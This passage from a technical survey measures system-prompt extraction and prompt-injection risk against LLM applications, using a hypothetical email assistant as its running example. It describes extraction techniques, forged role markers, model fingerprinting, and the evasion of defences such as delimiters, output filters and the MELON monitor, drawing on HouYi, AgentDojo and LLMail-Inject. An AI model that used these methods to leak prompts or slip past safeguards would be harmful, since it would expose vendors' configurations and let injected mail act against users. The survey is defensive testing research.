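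Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, works with any model. The application marks untrusted text with delimiters or an encoding and tells the model to treat it as data, as the email assistant does with its equals signs. The delimiter version protects poorly against forged turns. Chang and colleagues found that ChatInject succeeded more often against this defence than a plain injection did against no defence, on both Qwen3-235B and Grok-3, and the optimised attack of Deng and colleagues succeeded 76.62% of the time on GPT-4.1. These results don't cover the encoding version, which would at least change the forged markers' characters.

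Tokenizer settings can't protect the equals signs, because they were never reserved. The vendor could generate a new random delimiter for every request, so that an attacker who learns one can't reuse it in the next email. But misspelled markers worked for Yang and colleagues, which suggests that a model may also treat a string that only resembles the real delimiter as a boundary.

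## Measuring how much of the system prompt and tool list leaks

The email assistant's vendor needs to know which useful details an outsider can get: the equals signs, the rule about asking before sending mail, or the names and inputs of the two functions. Most extraction studies instead report a single score for the whole prompt, and that score depends heavily on how the researchers calculate it.

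### How the text gets out

An attacker can also get a system prompt without using the model, by looking in public repositories, configuration files or a program that customers install. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checked some of its extractions against prompts that others had recovered by decompiling Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent. Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, two similar products, are open source, so anyone can read their prompts in the code.

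Some owners publish their system prompts on purpose, as xAI did when it put Grok's on GitHub. Other people collect leaked prompts and post them. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) took some of its test material from such collections. A vendor should search these places first, since a model's refusals can't protect a prompt that is already public.

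Most research examines what models reveal when queried. The simplest queries ask the model for its instructions or tell it to repeat everything before the question. Others give it the beginning of a typical system prompt to continue, or ask for the instructions in another language or format. Some use social pressure, such as a claim of authority or an offer of help in return. An attacker can also ask for a little more in each of several turns. When Zheng and colleagues asked 41 models in a single message to describe their own instructions, 33 did so, though often vaguely.

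An agent can receive the query through untrusted text. Li and colleagues displayed their queries on web pages that six screen-operating agents read, and each agent leaked its instructions by typing them out.

Finally, an attacker can ask ordinary questions and have another model infer the instructions from the answers. This recovers the general task but few particulars. Li and colleagues tested two such methods, output2prompt and PRSA, on chatbots built on GPT-4o. The methods recovered an average of 0.3% and 4.8% of the prompt's key terms, respectively, compared with 16.5% for direct requests.

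### Scoring one leak by hand

Suppose the vendor's system prompt consists of these 20 words:

> Use search_mail to find messages. Use send_mail only after the user agrees. Text between rows of equals signs is email.

In one session, a tester gets a paraphrase:

> I can look through your inbox with search_mail. Before calling send_mail, I need your approval. Emails reach me inside lines of equals signs.

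In another session, the tester gets a copy of the prompt with two words changed, so that "only after" has become "even before".

| Measure | Paraphrase | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences copied exactly | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Words in the longest common subsequence | 5 of 20 (25%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Tool names recovered | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Rules recovered correctly | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The first two rows follow Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*. Their exact match requires every sentence of the prompt to appear in the extraction, so both of these fail. Their approximate match uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between:

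overlap = words in the LCS ÷ words in the real prompt.

For the paraphrase, the LCS is "search_mail", "send_mail", "of", "equals", "signs". An overlap of 90% counts as a successful extraction, so the altered copy passes even though an attacker reading it would wrongly conclude that the assistant sends mail without asking. The paraphrase fails, although it preserves every tool name and rule.

Definitions also differ between studies. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) counts an exact match only when the whole response equals the prompt, so a correct copy with a polite opening line would fail.

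Semantic similarity is meant to detect leaked text even when it has been paraphrased. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, where 1 means the same direction. Scores based on vectors can still rate a reversed instruction above a faithful paraphrase. Li and colleagues compared an instruction to read a user's calendar with two rewrites. On BERTScore, which compares word vectors, a version telling the agent to refuse to read the calendar scored 96.7%, while a terse but faithful version scored 86.5%.

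Similarity scores can also be high when an extraction fails. Against the six agents, many of the older attacks recovered none of the key terms, yet their extractions still scored between 53% and 74% for sentence similarity. Two texts about operating a phone will score as similar because they share a topic. A score of 0.6 therefore means little unless the tester knows what a wrong guess about the same product would score.

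Li and colleagues propose counting key terms instead. They list names, domain terms and constraints from the real prompt and measure what share of them appears in the extraction. This is closer to what a defender needs, but it doesn't penalise additions. Their best example, a warehouse bot, scores 100% even though the extraction adds duties, such as regulatory compliance and supplier reliability, that the real prompt never mentions. A tester should also count invented items, and should read the rules instead of matching words, because the altered copy above is missing only the two words of the rule that matter.

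### Telling a real extraction from an invented one

A model asked for its instructions can make up plausible ones. The vendor can check the answer against the original, which an attacker usually doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can instead ask in many ways and check whether the answers agree. They used up to 105 queries per prompt. They also trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the real prompt an answer contained, given the other answers. The attacker keeps the answer with the highest estimate.

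When the estimate exceeded 90%, more than 90% of extractions were correct, except on the small model Alpaca-7B, where 80% were. Across 11 undefended models of that period, the attack approximately recovered between 68% and 95% of prompts.

Extractions of Claude 3 Sonnet's system prompt through several languages agreed with each other, but they lacked three sentences from a version published days earlier and contained one extra. Zhang and colleagues think Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in between.

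Zheng and colleagues apply a simpler version of this check to models from 2025 and 2026. They average the similarity between answers from repeated uses of one technique and the similarity between answers from different techniques, and call the extraction successful if the result is at least 0.7. Extraction met this threshold for all 41 models. This "100% success" means that the answers agreed, and the researchers distinguish agreement from accuracy in their limitations section.

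Repeated extractions can agree even when the system prompt is empty, because a model trained to be helpful and harmless will describe itself that way when asked. Zheng and colleagues rate 68% of their extractions as weak, containing only a basic identity and generic guidelines, and 2% as verbatim. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one under any technique, so repeating the question doesn't correct every error.

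The evidence is better where a reference prompt exists. The prompt extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI published, and the prompt extracted from a Claude Code subagent had a similarity of 0.94 to the decompiled text. In controlled runs with a known prompt, agreement also correlated with accuracy at 0.94. These results support the check when a prompt exists, but they can't show that each of the 41 models had one.

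A vendor can tell whether extracted text is a real leak with two controls. It can run the same queries with the system prompt removed, since whatever still comes out isn't a leak. It can also rename a tool in a test copy, for example from `send_mail` to a random word. A real extraction will contain the new name.

### The SPE-LLM results from 2025

Das and colleagues used their test framework, SPE-LLM, to run three kinds of extraction query against five models. The first kind gives the model step-by-step instructions, the second shows it examples of the desired answer, and the third hides the request between harmless questions and adds a reminder about format. The system prompts came from three public datasets, two with short prompts (1,250 and 254) and one with longer prompts, of which they used 200. They counted an attack as successful if the cosine similarity between the response and the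 real prompt was at least 0.9.

They also tested three defences: an instruction not to reveal the prompt, such instructions before and after the prompt, and an output filter. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the nine combinations of query and dataset.

| Model | No defence (%) | Instruction (%) | Instructions before and after (%) | Output filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
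| Llama-3 8B | 67.3–99.0 | 0–16.5 | 0–5.0 | 0–32.3 |
| Falcon-3 7B | 53.5–95.2 | 1.4–78.7 | 0–6.0 | 0.5–7.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 68.0–89.4 | 64.6–74.5 | 19.2–68.0 | 0–20.9 |
| GPT-4 | 45.5–99.2 | 0 | 0–1.0 | 0–0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.7–80.0 | 0 | 0 | 0–2.0 |

Without a defence, all five models leaked a good deal. GPT-4.1, the newest, usually leaked less than GPT-4. On the long prompts, however, the step-by-step queries succeeded 80% of the time against GPT-4.1, compared with 45.5% against GPT-4.

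Das and colleagues conclude that short prompts are more vulnerable on every model, but in their own results GPT-4.1 and Gemma-2 leaked the long prompts more often under all three kinds of query. Also, for each model and dataset, the success rates under the instruction defence are identical to the last decimal for all three kinds of query. Separate runs are very unlikely to match so exactly, so these figures may be one measurement repeated three times.

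### What the 2026 studies add

Neither 2026 study repeats this test, so there are no comparable figures to show whether leakage has since risen or fallen. Li and colleagues attack only GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Zheng and colleagues test newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025, but they report average similarity, whereas Das and colleagues count successes above a threshold.

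In *Just Ask*, a coding agent carries out the extraction. It has 28 techniques, half of them single messages and half multi-turn plans, and it chooses the technique *s* with the highest value of

average success of *s* + √2 × √(ln *N* ÷ *n*),

where *N* is the number of attempts so far and *n* the number that used *s*. The second term is large for techniques the agent has rarely tried, so it explores a little before settling on what works against this target.

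Adapting the attack helps, but unevenly. Against a known 1,168-token prompt on Claude Sonnet 4, a plain request with no technique reached a similarity of about 0.80, and more attempts didn't improve it. The full adaptive method reached 0.889 after ten attempts. With three attempts each, it scored slightly higher than Raccoon, an older catalogue of handwritten queries, on GPT-4o (0.727 versus 0.701), but much lower on DeepSeek V3 (0.752 versus 0.950). On the two open-source products, it scored lower on Gemini CLI (0.872 versus 0.919) and higher on Codex CLI (0.671 versus 0.589). Testers should therefore run both a fixed catalogue and an adaptive attack.

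In a system with several agents, one agent can also extract another's prompt. When Zheng and colleagues asked Claude Code to compare its prompt with those of its subagents, it immediately printed 6,973 tokens of its own prompt. The subagents first refused the same request, but complied when the main agent used extraction techniques on them. The recovered text included one subagent's read-only rule and another's rules about changing code repositories.

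Li and colleagues start with a template of what a system prompt usually contains, then recover one part at a time, using each recovered part to ask for the next. On 150 prompts, ranging from about 100 to over 4,000 tokens, the extractions contained 30.9% of the key terms on average. The share varied far too widely across the six agents to support a general statement about how much agents leak, from 4.0% for SeeAct, a web agent with very long tool descriptions, to 76.9% for MobileAgent.

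### Tool names

Testers should give tool descriptions their own score, because a test or filter that looks only at the system prompt will miss them where the software adds them separately. For each tool, the tester should record whether the extraction gives its exact name, its inputs and any condition on its use. One answer from the warehouse bot revealed all three of its functions and the rule that it checks expected demand when stock falls below ten units.

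An attacker can also infer a tool from the product's behaviour. For example, an assistant that offers to send an email reply must have some function for sending mail, even if the function's name is hidden.

### The model behind the application

The tests of forged turns showed that, to imitate role markers, an attacker mainly needs to know which model the application uses. Asking the model is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few models gave their own names correctly and that several gave the name of another developer's model. OpenChat 3.5, for instance, identified itself as ChatGPT. The system prompt can also give the model a false name.

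LLMmap instead identifies a model from its answers to eight fixed queries. Some are about the model's origin or training, and even a wrong answer can help identify it. Others are ethical questions, text that mixes languages, or harmful requests, which models refuse in their own recognisable phrases. The tool converts each query and answer into a vector, and a small neural network combines the vectors to choose a model version.

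The researchers tested it on simulated applications whose system prompts and settings were absent from its training data. In 2024 it identified 42 model versions with 95.3% accuracy, reaching 90% after three queries. Its accuracy was lowest, about 85%, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it confused with a fine-tuned version of that model. This mistake would matter little to someone who only wants the chat template, because a fine-tuned model usually keeps the original model's template.

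These figures don't carry over to the models of 2026. The tool can recognise a new model without retraining if someone stores a sample of that model's behaviour. Accuracy for models added this way averaged 81.2%, which is probably the better guide to what a tester would get today. An earlier method from Zhang and colleagues ran the extracted prompt on each candidate model and chose the one whose answers most resembled the application's. It was right 71.7% of the time with six candidates, but it needs a successful extraction first.

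*Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes a method that distinguishes 14 models behind browsing agents by the actions and timings a website records. The owner of a page that an agent visits could therefore learn which model it runs on without querying it. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), methods that use only a model's outputs are still less reliable than those with access to its weights, because outputs vary from run to run.

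Hiding which model an application uses is difficult. Pasquini and colleagues tried a filter that detected answers containing the model's name or a typical refusal and replaced them with another model's answer. The filter cut LLMmap's accuracy at identifying the model by more than half, but accuracy returned to nearly its old level when the attacker switched to other kinds of query. The filter also degrades legitimate answers, since a customer who asks something the assistant must refuse gets a reply from a different model.

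### Running the test

The vendor has the original prompt, which makes the measurement easier than the attacker's task.

1. **Record the real input.** Save the system prompt and tool descriptions as the model receives them, and list the tool names, inputs, rules, delimiters and numerical limits.
2. **Search outside the model.** Check installed packages, repositories, configuration files and public collections of leaked prompts.
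3. **Query by type.** Use direct, translated, reformatted and multi-turn requests, several times each and in fresh sessions. For an agent, also place requests in the emails or pages it reads.
4. **Score each item** as recovered, altered, missing or invented, and report verbatim overlap separately. Combine the sessions as well, because an attacker can put together fragments from several answers.
5. **Run the controls**, with no system prompt and with a renamed tool.
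6. **Repeat with each defence switched on**, including requests for paraphrases and translations.

A test that stops after the first refusal will understate the leak. Of the 41 models Zheng and colleagues tested, eight resisted single requests but leaked over several turns.

### What defences achieve

An instruction to keep the prompt secret is very easy to add, and it appeared highly effective on GPT-4.1 in SPE-LLM. Zheng and colleagues found much less benefit. They compared a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt with a detailed one that described known attack types and how to respond to each. The figures measure similarity to the real prompt, so lower is better.

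| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Das and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the similarity is 0.9 or more, so their success rate can be 0% even when attacks extract a good paraphrase. Every average in this table is below 0.9, even with no defence.

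Zheng and colleagues' scores all stay above 0.5 under the detailed instruction, but this alone doesn't support their conclusion that substantial information still leaks. In the agent tests by Li and colleagues, extractions with none of the key terms also scored at least 0.5, though the two studies may have used different embedding models. When Li and colleagues tested an instruction defence, similarity for their own attack fell only from 81.4% to 72.6%, while the share of key terms fell from 49.9% to 14.6%. The instruction therefore protected the details much better than the similarity score suggests. However, Li and colleagues hadn't adapted their attack to the defence, so a determined attacker might recover more.

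Output filters compare the answer with the system prompt and block it if they share a long enough run of words. In SPE-LLM, this kept most attack success rates below 8%, but the attacks weren't designed to avoid a filter. Zhang and colleagues had already tested attacks designed to do so. Their filter blocked any answer sharing five consecutive words with the prompt, and it reduced the original attack's success rate to 0% on three models, including GPT-4. They then asked models to disguise the text in a way the attacker could reverse. Against Llama-2-70B, this approximately recovered 68% to 80% of prompts despite the filter, but it recovered almost none against the much smaller Alpaca-7B. The filter failed where the model was capable enough to follow the request, so newer models may be more vulnerable, even though these results are from 2023.

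A paraphrase gets past the same filter without any disguise. The paraphrase of the email assistant's prompt shares at most three consecutive words with the original ("of equals signs"), so a five-word filter would let it through while blocking the altered copy with the wrong rule. Zheng and colleagues rated only 2% of their extractions as verbatim, so a filter for copied text would probably have missed much of what they recovered.

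A planted marker string, or canary, is a random string that the vendor puts in the system prompt and looks for in outputs. None of the four extraction studies reports testing one, so its detection rate is unknown. It should catch complete copies with almost no false alarms, but miss paraphrases and partial copies that leave it out. It may be more useful after a leak. If the string turns up in a public collection, the vendor knows the text came from its product, and a different string for each customer would show whose copy it was.

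## Estimating how much the information helps an injected prompt

An extraction test shows the email assistant's vendor which details an outsider can get, but not whether those details help an attacker succeed more often. That depends on the kind of detail, because each kind changes a different part of the injected prompt.

| What the attacker knows | What it changes in the prompt | In the email assistant | What an attacker can do without it |
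|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | Its form: where the quoted text seems to end | The rows of equals signs | Try a look-alike, or stay inside the quotation |
| Names of tools and objects | Its target: the action, and the person, file or topic it concerns | The function for sending mail; the timber delivery | Describe the action in ordinary words |
| System prompt | Its fit with the rules the model already has | The rule about asking before sending mail | Guess the rules from how the product behaves |

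The model can fill some of these gaps itself. It already has the tool descriptions in its input, so if an email asks it in plain English to send a message, it can supply the function's exact name. But it can't make up for a missing topic. If the assistant fetches only emails about timber, an email that never mentions timber won't reach the model.

### HouYi, an early method that infers the context first

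Liu, Deng and colleagues made the study of the target an explicit step in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023). Their tool, HouYi, attacks an application from the outside, without access to its system prompt or knowledge of the model behind it. It works in three phases:

1. **Context inference.** HouYi takes example questions from the application's documentation, submits them and records the answers. A language model then reads the record and infers the application's purpose, the kind of question it expects and the format of its inputs and outputs.
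2. **Prompt generation.** HouYi combines three pieces of text. The "framework" resembles a normal request, the "separator" is meant to end the context that the builder set up, and the "disruptor" carries the attacker's instruction.
3. **Feedback.** A language model judges the application's reply. If the attack failed, HouYi picks a new framework and a new kind of separator and tries again.

HouYi's design came out of a pilot study in which three older kinds of attack mostly failed on ten commercial applications. Some applications treated the user's text as material to analyse, so they commented on an injected instruction instead of following it. Others displayed only output in a fixed format. HouYi's inferred context addresses both obstacles, and the tool succeeded at least once on 31 of 36 applications (86.1%).

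That figure is out of date, since the applications are from 2023 and HouYi itself ran on GPT-3.5. The standard of success was also loose, because it included getting an application to write a sorting program, which a general chatbot might do on request.

The figure also doesn't show what context inference contributed, because Liu and colleagues never ran HouYi without it. Their ablation (a test that removes parts of a method to see what each one adds) varied only the separator. Separators that referred to the application's own task exposed vulnerabilities in more applications than separators that changed the language or used only escape characters. This is weak evidence that knowing an application's purpose helps, because the three kinds of separator also differ in many other ways.

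In 13 of the 31 applications, HouYi also got the application to print what appeared to be its system prompt, so the attack did not need that prompt at the start. *SoK* (2026), a classification of injection techniques, lists HouYi's separators among the features of an injected prompt but puts its context inference under "search method", along with the feedback loop. On that view, studying the target and trying variants on it are two ways to arrive at the same text, and the useful comparison is how much effort each takes.

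### Attackers who know, don't know or guess wrong

In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) varied the attacker's knowledge in tests on GPT-4o. Each injected message told the agent about an important extra task, and they changed only how the message addressed the model and referred to the user.

| Names in the injection | Attack success rate (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral ("the model", "the user") | 45.8 | – |
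| Correct user | 46.1 | +0.3 |
| Correct model | 44.8 | −1.0 |
| Both correct | 47.7 | +1.9 |
| Wrong user | 23.2 | −22.6 |
| Wrong model | 23.7 | −22.1 |

Correct names made almost no difference, while one wrong name halved the success rate. With the benchmark's 629 attack cases, chance alone can easily move a rate near 46% by two points, so correct names may not have helped at all. The drop from a wrong name is far too large to be chance. Presumably the wrong name makes the message look as if it were meant for someone else.

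*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) later repeated the test and also found that correct names raised success, by 4.1%, but that wrong guesses lowered it only slightly. The large penalty for wrong guesses in the earlier test may therefore be specific to one model and one wording.

An injection's wording and position matter more than names. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, picking the best of four phrasings for each task raised the success rate by another 10%, and injections near the end of a tool's response did best, succeeding up to 70% of the time. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long documents, also found that later injections did better. In code review, moving the injection from the front of the input to the end raised the success rate from 0.53 to 0.87. An attacker can put an instruction at the end of an email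 without any secret information, but the application decides where that email goes in the prompt.

Knowing what the user asked may not help much either. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) tested attacks on AI coding editors through the coding-rule files that the editors read. Between 17 and 19 of 20 attacks succeeded whatever the developer typed, whereas the framing of the injected text made a clear difference. But with success rates so close to the maximum, the test could hardly have shown a benefit from knowing the user's request better.

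The closest test of a hidden instruction is an attack on a defence called MELON. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a fixed request to summarise the tool outputs. If the second run makes the same tool calls as the first, MELON treats those calls as injected. The defence relies on attackers not knowing the replacement request. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Llama-3.3-70B with an automated search for successful injections. The search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence. With full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, it quickly found injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and success rose to 95%.

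Those 19 points are the best available indication of how much a leaked instruction can help an attack, but they also include the benefit of knowing how MELON works, which an attacker could learn from the published paper without extracting anything.

None of these experiments compares attackers who have the system prompt with attackers who lack it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) says that attackers typically need an initial reconnaissance phase because they often lack the system prompt, but it does not measure how much that phase helps.

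### What the LLMail-Inject contestants learned by trial

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant much like the vendor's product. The assistant's only tool sent mail, and contestants wrote emails meant to make it send a message to a set address while it summarised an inbox or answered a question. Over two phases, 839 people made 461,640 submissions.

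The organisers withheld most of what an extraction test looks for: the system prompt, the exact delimiters and the names of the tool and its inputs. They even added a random suffix to the tool's name so that nobody could guess it. Contestants couldn't read the assistant's replies. They did know what the tool was for, the general shape of a call to it, how the assistant selected emails and which defence was running. After each submission, the website showed whether

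- the assistant had retrieved the email,
- the defence had missed it,
- the assistant had called the tool,
- the address was right, and
- the content was right.

Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions passed every stage, about 3,000 out of 370,724. But contestants could keep trying. For teams that succeeded in that phase, the next table counts the submissions made before the first success.

| Defence | Average submissions before first success | Standard deviation |
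|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 426 |
| TaskTracker (looks for signs of a changed task in a model's internal activations) | 159 | 519 |
| A language model that judges each email | 506 | 948 |

The standard deviations are larger than the averages, so a few teams that needed thousands of attempts probably account for much of each average. Teams also reused solutions across levels of the contest, which lowers the counts.

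The delimiters are the closest match to the assistant's equals signs. Some levels used Spotlighting, with delimiters that contestants never saw and a marker in place of every space. On the level where the attacker also had to make the assistant send out a figure from another email, 53% of the teams that tried the Spotlighting version with GPT-4o-mini eventually solved it. Keeping the delimiters secret didn't stop those teams, although the contest results can't show how much sooner they would have succeeded if they had known the exact strings.

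Five leading teams described what they had learned. These are self-reports, but they agree on several points. Public role markers helped on nearly every level, and a structure that worked once usually worked again elsewhere. One team had a language model rewrite a working email, and about one in 10 to 15 rewrites succeeded. Phi-3, the weaker of the two models, obeyed direct instructions, while GPT-4o-mini responded better to requests that seemed part of the summarising task. A second-phase team wrote that its first breakthrough always came from finding any prompt that reliably triggered a tool call.

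Most of this knowledge is about models and defences, and little is about the particular application. One team found that text written in the syntax of a tool call was easier to detect than ordinary language. If that holds elsewhere, an attacker who extracts the exact name of the mail function may do better to describe the action in ordinary language than to use that name.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the attacks on models that the contest hadn't used. The unadapted attacks succeeded 58.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 47.0% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with high reasoning. The researchers also tried them on a coding agent built on GPT-4o, with a new system prompt and a new task, and success fell from 58% to 37%, a drop of about a third. Some of that drop may reflect a poorer fit with the new rules, and some may reflect the change of task.

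In a more recent test, GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new prompts using a list of techniques that had worked in the contest, with no feedback from the target models. Of these, 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. An attacker who knows only general techniques can still succeed, but would need about 50 such prompts for one success against GPT-5.2, the more resistant model.

### A formula for the overall gain

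Discovery can give an attacker correct information, wrong information or none. The overall success rate is the average of the three cases, weighted by how often each occurs:

S = q·s1 + w·sw + (1 − q − w)·s0

Here q and w are the chances of ending up with correct and with wrong information, and s1, sw and s0 are the attack success rates with correct, wrong and no information.

For an example, take the average rates that Chang and colleagues measured for injections with and without forged role markers, 32.05% and 5.18%. Suppose that the attacker identifies the right markers 80% of the time and otherwise knows that the attempt has failed, so that w = 0:

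S = 0.8 × 32.05% + 0.2 × 5.18% = 25.64% + 1.04% ≈ 26.7%

Discovery then adds about 21.5 points to the plain attack's 5.18%. The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The two rates apply to this product, although they are averages over six models.
- An attacker without the information falls back on the plain attack. In practice, they might try another model's markers.
- Applications that leak are no more obedient to injections than those that don't.
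- The 80% is an invented figure, and the attacker makes one attempt, with no charge for the queries spent on discovery.

Wrong information needs more care than the example suggests. Acting on what discovery turns up beats ignoring it only if

q·(s1 − s0) > w·(s0 − sw).

The next table applies the formula to two sets of rates. Both rows assume that the attacker is right 80% of the time. The value of sw in the first row is the worst possible case, not a measurement.

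| Information | s0 (%) | s1 (%) | sw (%) | S (%) | Better than no information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role markers | 5.18 | 32.05 | 0 | 25.6 | Yes |
| Names in AgentDojo | 45.8 | 47.7 | 23.2 | 42.8 | No |

Guessing the role markers risks little, because the plain attack rarely works. Even if every wrong guess made the attack fail, guessing would help an attacker who was right more than about 16% of the time. Guessing the names helps only if the attacker is right more than 92% of the time. Below that, writing "the user" works better. The smaller penalty for wrong guesses in the 2025 repeat would lower the 92% threshold considerably.

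The formula covers a single attempt, but most attackers try more than once. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* proposes counting the prompts needed for a success instead, which average about 1/p if each prompt works with probability p. That is about 19 prompts at the 5.18% success rate without the information, and about three at the 32.05% rate with it. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the attacker needs 57 prompts without the information and eight with it.

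Correct information would then save this attacker 49 prompts, so discovering it would be worthwhile only if it took fewer than 49 queries. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which overstates the uninformed attacker's chances against targets that resist every repetition of the same attack, but understates them if the attacker changes the prompt after each failure, as a sensible attacker would.

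### Search as a substitute for discovery

Automated search takes that second idea to its limit and is the most serious argument against treating discovery as a necessary stage. In tests on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, Nasr and colleagues started with a pool of candidate injections. A language model proposed new versions, the software ran the agent on each one, and another model scored from 1 to 10 how close the injection had come to the attacker's goal. The best candidates and the agent's outputs then guided the next round, up to 800 queries per scenario.

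| Model | Defence | Fixed attack (%) | Search (%) | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30 | 100 | 13 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | None | 35 | 100 | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | None added (trained to resist injection) | 5 | 96 | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0 | 75 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 14 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0 | 47 | 73.5 |

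When an attack takes a median of only 13 or 14 queries, prior discovery can save few of them. The adaptive extraction attack of Zheng and colleagues used ten attempts to recover a good approximation of one system prompt. An attacker with this kind of access to a model like undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore gain almost nothing by extracting the prompt first.

However, Nasr and colleagues supplied the search with the tool calls the attacker wanted and with the agent's actions after every attempt. The search therefore replaced knowledge of form and fit, the first and last rows of the opening table, but not knowledge of the target. Using the agent's actions to refine the attack is still discovery, since the attacker gains information from the application, but it happens during the attack, so there is no separate stage for a defender to notice.

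Indirect attackers usually lack such feedback unless they can practise on their own copy of the product, for example through a subscription. The LLMail-Inject contestants had only the yes-or-no flags and averaged 89 to 506 submissions. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but poorer feedback is one likely reason for the gap.

People can still beat the search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one human contestant succeeded in every scenario. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. The contestants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know whether a defence was running. The comparison isn't quite fair, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, because hundreds of people tried some scenarios and the search ran only once on each.

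Newer results suggest that search doesn't always succeed quickly. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an adaptive attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries to the defending model, and an existing automated attack broke 2. The targets differ from those of 2025, so these figures don't measure a trend. They show that some systems resist attackers limited to a small number of queries, and a shortcut could help considerably against those systems.

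The same paper found that a ready-made database of attack strategies helped a weaker attacking model more than a stronger one. The database held general techniques, not facts about the target. Leaked system prompts may likewise help the least capable attackers most, but this is an untested guess.

*Learning to Inject* (2026) trains a model to write injections, using the results of earlier attempts. Without that training, success fell by 10% in relative terms on one target and by 47% on a harder one, which adds to the evidence that learning from earlier attempts helps more against harder targets. The attacking model also received the user's task, which the sender of an email would normally have to guess.

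These studies make it unlikely that attackers need a system prompt to write a good injection. Apart from the MELON test, they don't compare the same search with and without inside information, so they don't show whether having the prompt would have shortened the search.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

The vendor can run the missing comparison, since it owns the system prompt and can decide who sees it. The test needs four groups of attack runs against the same assistant:

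- **No information.** The attacker has the goal and the product's public description.
- **Correct information.** The attacker also receives one real item, such as the delimiter, the tool list or the system prompt.
- **Wrong information.** The attacker receives the same kind of item from a different product, at about the same length.
- **Own discovery.** The attacker starts with nothing and may spend part of the budget on extraction.

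The second group shows the most a leak could help an attacker, because its information is accurate and takes no effort to obtain. The fourth shows how much of that benefit remains after the attacker has spent resources obtaining the information. The third supplies sw and controls for the length of the briefing. A longer briefing may change how an attacking model writes, whatever it contains, and without the wrong-information group the vendor could mistake that effect for the value of the secret.

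Everything else should stay the same across the groups:

| Hold fixed | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings, system prompt, tools and defences | A change in any of them can alter the success rate by itself |
| User's request and attacker's goal | Some goals are much harder than others |
| Position of the injected text | In *LongPIBench*, it moved success from 0.53 to 0.87 |
| Attacking model and its general instructions | A stronger attacker may need the information less |
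| Feedback after each attempt | Full outputs guide a search much better than a yes or no |
| Total queries to the assistant | Otherwise the group that made more attempts may win for that reason alone |

The query count must include extraction. If each group is allowed 100 queries and the fourth uses 20 to recover the system prompt, it has 80 left for the attack. The vendor should report the success rate after 1, 10, 25 and 100 queries, because the groups may have the same rate after 100 even if one reached it much sooner. Each scenario also needs several independent runs, because Nasr and colleagues found that results varied a lot between runs of the search.

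The test should score each attack by checking what the assistant did, such as whether it sent the email, rather than by relying on another model's judgment. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo does this with fixed checks on the state of the environment. AgentDojo also runs each of the attacker's tasks alone, as though the user had asked for it. If the assistant can't complete a task when asked directly, its failure under attack isn't evidence of resistance.

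The number of cases needed depends on the size of the effect the vendor wants to detect. A standard calculation assumes separate cases for each group and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Under those assumptions, a test needs about 30 cases per group to distinguish 5% from 32%, about 1,400 to distinguish 30% from 35%, and more than 10,000 to detect the 1.9-point difference in AgentDojo. Using the same cases in every group reduces these numbers, but 50 cases are still too few to show that a leak is harmless.

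Averages over successful runs can also be misleading. The median of 58 queries for GPT-5 Mini leaves out the quarter of scenarios that the search never solved. If correct information let the attacker solve some of those after 700 queries, the median would rise, and the information would appear to have slowed the attack. The success rate at each fixed query budget avoids this problem because it includes every scenario, solved or not.

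The vendor should test the delimiter, the tool list and the system prompt separately before combining them, since each needs a different fix. It should then judge the results at the number of queries a real attacker could make. A gap that appears at five queries and disappears by 100 matters for a stranger who can send only a few emails before someone notices, but far less for a subscriber who can practise in their own account.

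## Checking what hidden or encoded prompts depend on

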